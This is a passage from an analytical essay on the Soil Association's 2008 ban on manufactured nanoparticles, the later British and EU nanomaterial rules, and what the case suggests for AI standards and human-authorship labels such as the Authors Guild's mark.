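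In the standards she quotes, the Soil Association replies that the organic movement must own its rules because they are "too precious and too important" to leave to the authorities alone, and that the movement needs to be able to respond to new knowledge and new threats. The history of nanotechnology supports the Association on speed, at least. Its council approved the ban in 2007, eleven years before EU organic law addressed the subject. That is a reason to let private bodies write rules early, but they are still responsible for explaining what the rules mean.

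### Public rules in Britain and the EU

British official bodies considered the same uncertainties but did not recommend a ban. In November 2008, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent adviser to the government, reported that it had found no evidence that manufactured nanomaterials had harmed people or the environment, but it thought testing was falling well behind innovation. It wanted regulators to focus more on how a material behaves than on its size.

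The House of Lords committee, which had received the Soil Association's memorandum as evidence, reported in January 2010. It supported case-by-case safety assessment of nanotechnology in food, and pointed out that this worked as a selective moratorium, since products without adequate safety data would not get approval. It advised against a fixed 100 nm limit in the legal definition and, like the Royal Commission, gave more weight to changes in how a material functions. It also opposed general labelling of nanomaterials on food packets, and suggested that the Food Standards Agency keep a public register.

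Since July 2013, EU cosmetics law has required manufacturers to put "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial in the ingredients list. The law covers manufactured materials of 1 to 100 nm that are insoluble or persist in the body, which is close to the dividing line Lord Krebs suggested to witnesses in 2009. A similar labelling rule for engineered nanomaterials in food took effect in December 2014, and since 2018 new foods consisting of them have needed approval before sale. Great Britain kept the labelling rules when it left the EU.

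These laws dealt with much of the Association's original complaint, that companies could sell nanoparticles without telling anyone. A shopper who wants to avoid them in sunscreen can now read the label instead of relying on an organic symbol. However, a cream made with uniform 110 nm grains needs no "nano" on its label, although it would have failed the 2008 test.

The EU also came to a different conclusion about the product that had prompted the ban. In 2016 it authorised nanoscale titanium dioxide as an ultraviolet filter, at up to 25% of a product, but not in sprays or other products that people might inhale. Nanoscale zinc oxide received similar approval the same year. The Association had complained in 2008 that European scientists had not assessed the nanoscale forms specifically, but by 2016 they had done so.

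In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider titanium dioxide (E171), a white food colouring, safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the colouring from food in January 2022, with a transition period that ended that August. British food regulators did not accept that the evidence justified a ban, and it stayed legal in Great Britain. The EU ban applies in Northern Ireland, which still follows EU food rules.

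The EU banned the food additive E171 (titanium dioxide) at every particle size, though only some of the pigment's particles are nanoscale. The decision therefore does not prove that the Soil Association was right to ban manufactured nanoparticles. The concern was about eating titanium dioxide, so the decision has little bearing on sunscreen. It did not affect organic food, because organic law permits only a short list of additives and titanium dioxide is not on it.

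### The position in 2026

EU organic law now excludes engineered nanomaterials from organic food. When Ludlow was writing in 2017, the proposed reform of that law did not mention nanotechnology. Article 7 of the final version, Regulation 2018/848, includes "the exclusion of food containing, or consisting of, engineered nanomaterials" among its principles for processing organic food, and has applied since January 2022. The regulation does not name the Soil Association, but EU laws rarely credit campaigners, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the British ban had any influence.

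The regulation takes its definition of nanomaterials from the EU's law on new foods. The definition covers intentionally produced materials with dimensions "of the order of 100 nm or less", so whether it includes a 110 nm particle could be disputed. It also covers larger clumps that keep nanoscale properties, which the Association's 2008 press release had not clearly addressed.

The rules therefore differ within the United Kingdom. In Northern Ireland the exclusion is law, and the Soil Association's (2025) food and drink standards there list it as a requirement of the EU regulation, not as one of the charity's own stricter rules. In Great Britain, according to the Soil Association, businesses are still certified under two older EU regulations, 834/2007 and 889/2008, which remained in force after Brexit. The framework regulation, 834/2007, does not expressly address nanotechnology, so a specific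 exclusion in Great Britain depends on the certifier. The November 2014 edition of the Association's own standards, which Ludlow examined, still included the 200 nm and 125 nm limits.

Organic law in Great Britain and Ireland does not cover the manufacture of cosmetics, so organic claims on a face cream still depend on private standards. The "nano" label is a separate legal safeguard.

Great Britain may yet adopt the EU rule that excludes engineered nanomaterials from organic food. In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to work towards a common area for food and plant health, intended to cover organic rules, in which Britain would follow EU rules as they changed. If an agreement on those terms brings Regulation 2018/848 into force in Great Britain, companies there will no longer be able to avoid the exclusion by changing certifier, as they could with the Soil Association's ban in 2008.

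## What the case offers to AI standards and labels

Nobody appears to have published on what the Soil Association's ban could teach artificial intelligence (AI) schemes. The comparisons here between the two are therefore new and untested, except where a named author draws one. The closest published work comes from legal scholars of nanotechnology who later wrote about AI, and from a British start-up that certifies books by human authors as "organic literature".

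### How the ban compares with other soft law

Soft law means codes, standards and guidelines that set expectations but that no government directly enforces. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) reviewed eleven such schemes in the United States, the EU and internationally. The Soil Association's ban was not among them. The eleven included workplace guidance from a US government research institute and a risk-assessment procedure that the chemical company DuPont wrote with the campaign group Environmental Defense.

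Abbott and colleagues divide regulation into five steps: getting an issue onto the agenda, agreeing on rules, helping organisations apply them, monitoring compliance, and giving organisations a reason to comply. All eleven schemes had worked on the agenda, and several had adopted rules. Few did much to promote those rules, and none had significant monitoring or strong incentives. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary reporting programme, 31 companies submitted existing information on 132 materials, but only four joined the part that involved producing new data. The reports left out about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the American market.

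The ban did better than all eleven on monitoring and incentives, because the Association already inspected its licensees and could withdraw a symbol that helped them sell their products. CENARIOS, a European label with outside audits, was the closest of the eleven in design, but Abbott and colleagues found no public sign of progress after 2008.

The review also considers how much people have to change to comply with a scheme, since high compliance means little if they have to change almost nothing. The EU's code for nanotechnology research, for example, calls for work that is safe, ethical and comprehensible to the public, which leaves researchers to decide for themselves whether they comply. The ban was much more definite, but it seems to have required few changes from licensees, so good compliance would have proved little.

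The Association was also an unusual body to run such a scheme. Most of the eleven involved companies heavily, and only the Foresight Institute, a think tank with no power to enforce its guidelines, was purely a civil society body. Abbott and colleagues warn that the public may not trust voluntary standards that come from industry. Henson reports a similar concern in *Private food standards*, that dominant food companies can write rules that take little account of weaker groups. The Soil Association is less exposed to this criticism. According to its *How are organic standards set?*, its standards board now includes three lay members who represent consumers, and the chair is independent of its certification schemes.

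### From nanotechnology to AI

Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, apply the experience of nanotechnology to AI. They conclude that international technical standards did more than any other tool to fill the gaps in nanotechnology governance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published 95 such standards for nanotechnology by November 2021. However, a limited number of countries drafted them, and participation fees can keep poorer groups out. For AI, Johnson and Bowman prefer partnerships between governments, companies and civil society to a treaty, which would take years to negotiate and would not bind companies.

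*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a study by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, examined certification in fields such as aviation, healthcare and sustainability. It found that effective schemes are transparent, adaptable and able to work alongside schemes elsewhere. The Soil Association's ban has a mixed record on these points. The Association published exact limits, but they were unchanged in its 2014 standards and conflicted with Canada's.

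The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also found that some companies seek certification because of their values, others need a commercial reason, and the least interested may need compulsory rules. Most of the Soil Association's licensees had already chosen organic production, so the ban applied to the companies that were easiest to persuade.

The unit warns that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may go out of date. This is a bigger problem for AI than for sunscreen, because a titanium dioxide powder does not keep changing after an inspection. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using bias in large language models (systems that generate text) as their case study. Interviewees pointed out that these models change constantly, so a certificate might lose its value soon after a company received it. It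 may make more sense to certify the organisation instead.

### The debate over private AI standards

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for private AI standards. Mueller and Yoo argue that such standards are better than the realistic alternatives, chiefly government regulation, though not necessarily ideal. Their reasons are that people who build AI understand it better than officials do, that private bodies can revise their rules faster and work across borders, and that companies can try competing standards and keep the ones that work.

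One of Mueller and Yoo's examples resembles the argument over particle size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations. A Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set its threshold at 10²⁶. Mueller and Yoo argue that such numbers become outdated quickly, because the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computation. The computing threshold and the 200 nm limit both use a measurable quantity as a stand-in for danger, so they can miss a dangerous model below the threshold or a dangerous particle above the limit. A private body can change its rules quickly because it doesn't need a legislature, but it may not do so. The Association left its figures unchanged for years.

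The ban also wasn't especially quick for a private body, though it looks fast compared with governments. The Association took about three years from the first sunscreen application to final approval. Roberts and Ziosi say ISO takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, which they consider too slow for the newest AI.

Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may ignore voluntary standards or choose weak ones. They reply that if companies moved to a lenient standards body, campaigners and academics could stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that used the weaker one would then risk a public backlash, followed by regulation. Something similar happened in 2008, when the Soil Association published a strict rule and named several big brands as users of the technology. No known account of the ban mentions a backlash against these brands or that any of them changed its recipes. This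 is only one case, and nobody had shown that the products injured anyone, but it suggests that a strict standard puts little pressure on outsiders unless the public hears about it and cares.

Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too early, since an untested standard may give only an illusion of safety. Their example is a set of networking standards that ISO planned in advance in the 1980s. The set proved too complicated, and the internet instead uses standards produced by engineers who insisted on having working software first. The Soil Association also acted early, but its job was easier because it only had to work out how to recognise and exclude nanoparticles, not how to use them safely.

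Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees were less confident that standards bodies could handle AI's ethical questions. These bodies are used to settling technical disagreements, not disagreements about what is fair. One interviewee noted that a standard based on an American test for discrimination would be illegal in Britain. The test compares how often an employer selects people from different groups, and treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest as a warning sign. The Association avoided this difficulty because it had declared principles and could apply them to its own symbol. That is easier to justify when membership is optional than when everyone is expected to follow the standard.

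The interviewees also described unequal participation. One said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on well-understood problems and leave detailed technical tests to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. Following this advice would rule out most early standards like the Soil Association's, at least from ISO.

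### Labels for human work and licensed data

Several organisations already run AI labels that resemble the nanoparticle ban. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it in early 2026 to any author with a book published in the United States. People must have written the whole text, apart from a trivial amount such as a spell-checker's corrections. Non-members pay $10 a title and verify their identity, and authors can normally register up to ten titles a year. Readers can look up registered books in a public database.

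The Authors Guild does not check the books themselves. It says in its *Human Authored FAQ* that it knows of no truly reliable way to detect AI-generated text. It relies on a signed promise from the author, and can sue for breach of the licence or misuse of its trademark. The Guild points out that publishers also rely on authors' promises that their work is original, but a publisher knows the author and has a contract to enforce, while a reader who suspects a book can only report it.

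The rule's boundary is also less clear than the name suggests. In its launch announcement, the Guild said authors could use AI for brainstorming and outlining. In its FAQ, it allows this only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is against the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the AI's words appear in the book. The Soil Association's press release and standard differed in a similar way.

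Esme Dennys, founder of the British company Books By People, told Publishers Weekly (2025) that the company wanted to create a market for "organic literature" like the one for organic food. Its definition of the term, which Rare Book Monthly quotes, allows AI for spelling or formatting but not for generating or rewriting meaningful content. Geek Native's *Can an Organic Literature stamp save human authors from the AI flood?* describes a slightly looser rule that also permits brainstorming.

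Books By People certifies publishers rather than individual books. According to The Hustle's *In the AI age, human-made is the new organic*, a publisher fills in a questionnaire about its working methods and use of AI, and the company reviews its editorial practices and a sample of its titles. The company also plans annual spot checks. Dennys rejected AI-detection software as "too vulnerable to being deceived and making mistakes".

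To qualify for Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, an AI developer must have trained its model only on data that it owns, that rights holders have supplied under contract for training, that carries a suitable open licence, or that is in the public domain worldwide. This requirement is closer to a rule about ingredients, because it covers what went into the model and not how the model behaves.

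### Where the comparison holds

The Soil Association had a large advantage over these newer labels because shoppers already knew its symbol. In 2008 the ETC Group said the symbol appeared on more than 80% of the organic products sold in the UK. The Association could add a rule about nanoparticles without persuading anyone to look for a new logo. The book labels have to build recognition from nothing, and they compete with one another. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) lists Books By People and another company, Created by Humans, as alternatives.

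There is little evidence so far that readers trust these marks. More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. This is good evidence that authors want the mark, but not that readers notice it or buy more of the books. Recognition matters because the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that some sustainability labels had failed when consumers did not know them.

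AI-written text is also harder to define and detect than nanoparticles. The Association's size test was flawed, but a laboratory can measure a particle, and no comparable measurement shows whether a person wrote a paragraph. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* quotes an organiser of another scheme for human authors as admitting, "I cannot control if people lie."

Organic certification offers a partial answer, since it depends largely on inspecting how a business works. Books By People uses the same approach. But an organic inspector can visit the farm and read its records, whereas a publisher may not know what an author did at home. Fairly Trained's rule should be easier to verify if the developer discloses all its data, because contracts and licences are written records.

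The Soil Association's case for banning nanoparticles rested partly on safety. The AI book labels have one advantage over that ban, because they need no evidence of physical harm. A reader may prefer a novel by a person, and an honest label helps that reader find one.

A label works best when the person who might be harmed is also the one choosing the product. Someone worried about nanoparticles in sunscreen could buy another brand, just as someone who dislikes AI-written novels can look for a Human Authored mark. But bias can do harm when an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, to take one of Roberts and Ziosi's examples. The employer chooses the software, and the applicants may lose work because of it. A label on a rival product does not help the applicants if the employer ignores it.

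Large business customers can sometimes solve this by requiring their suppliers to be certified. Fairwork, an Oxford project on working conditions, offers a certification for AI supply chains and promotes it to companies' purchasing teams. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that such pressure will be as strong in AI as in some other industries, because general-purpose models have customers in many sectors and few of those customers can dictate terms.

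The 2008 ban let customers avoid nanoparticles in certified products, but it did not protect factory workers or rivers from those in uncertified products. That would have taken something like the general freeze the Soil Association also demanded. Similarly, a person can refuse to use an AI system and still be affected by what other people build with it.

Protecting people in that position usually takes law, and some now exists. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Soil Association acted before the state did in 2008, but private AI standards do not always come first. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies can use to show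 they comply with the AI Act. Some will come directly from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, but Roberts and Ziosi report that in other areas the international standards were judged inadequate for the Act.
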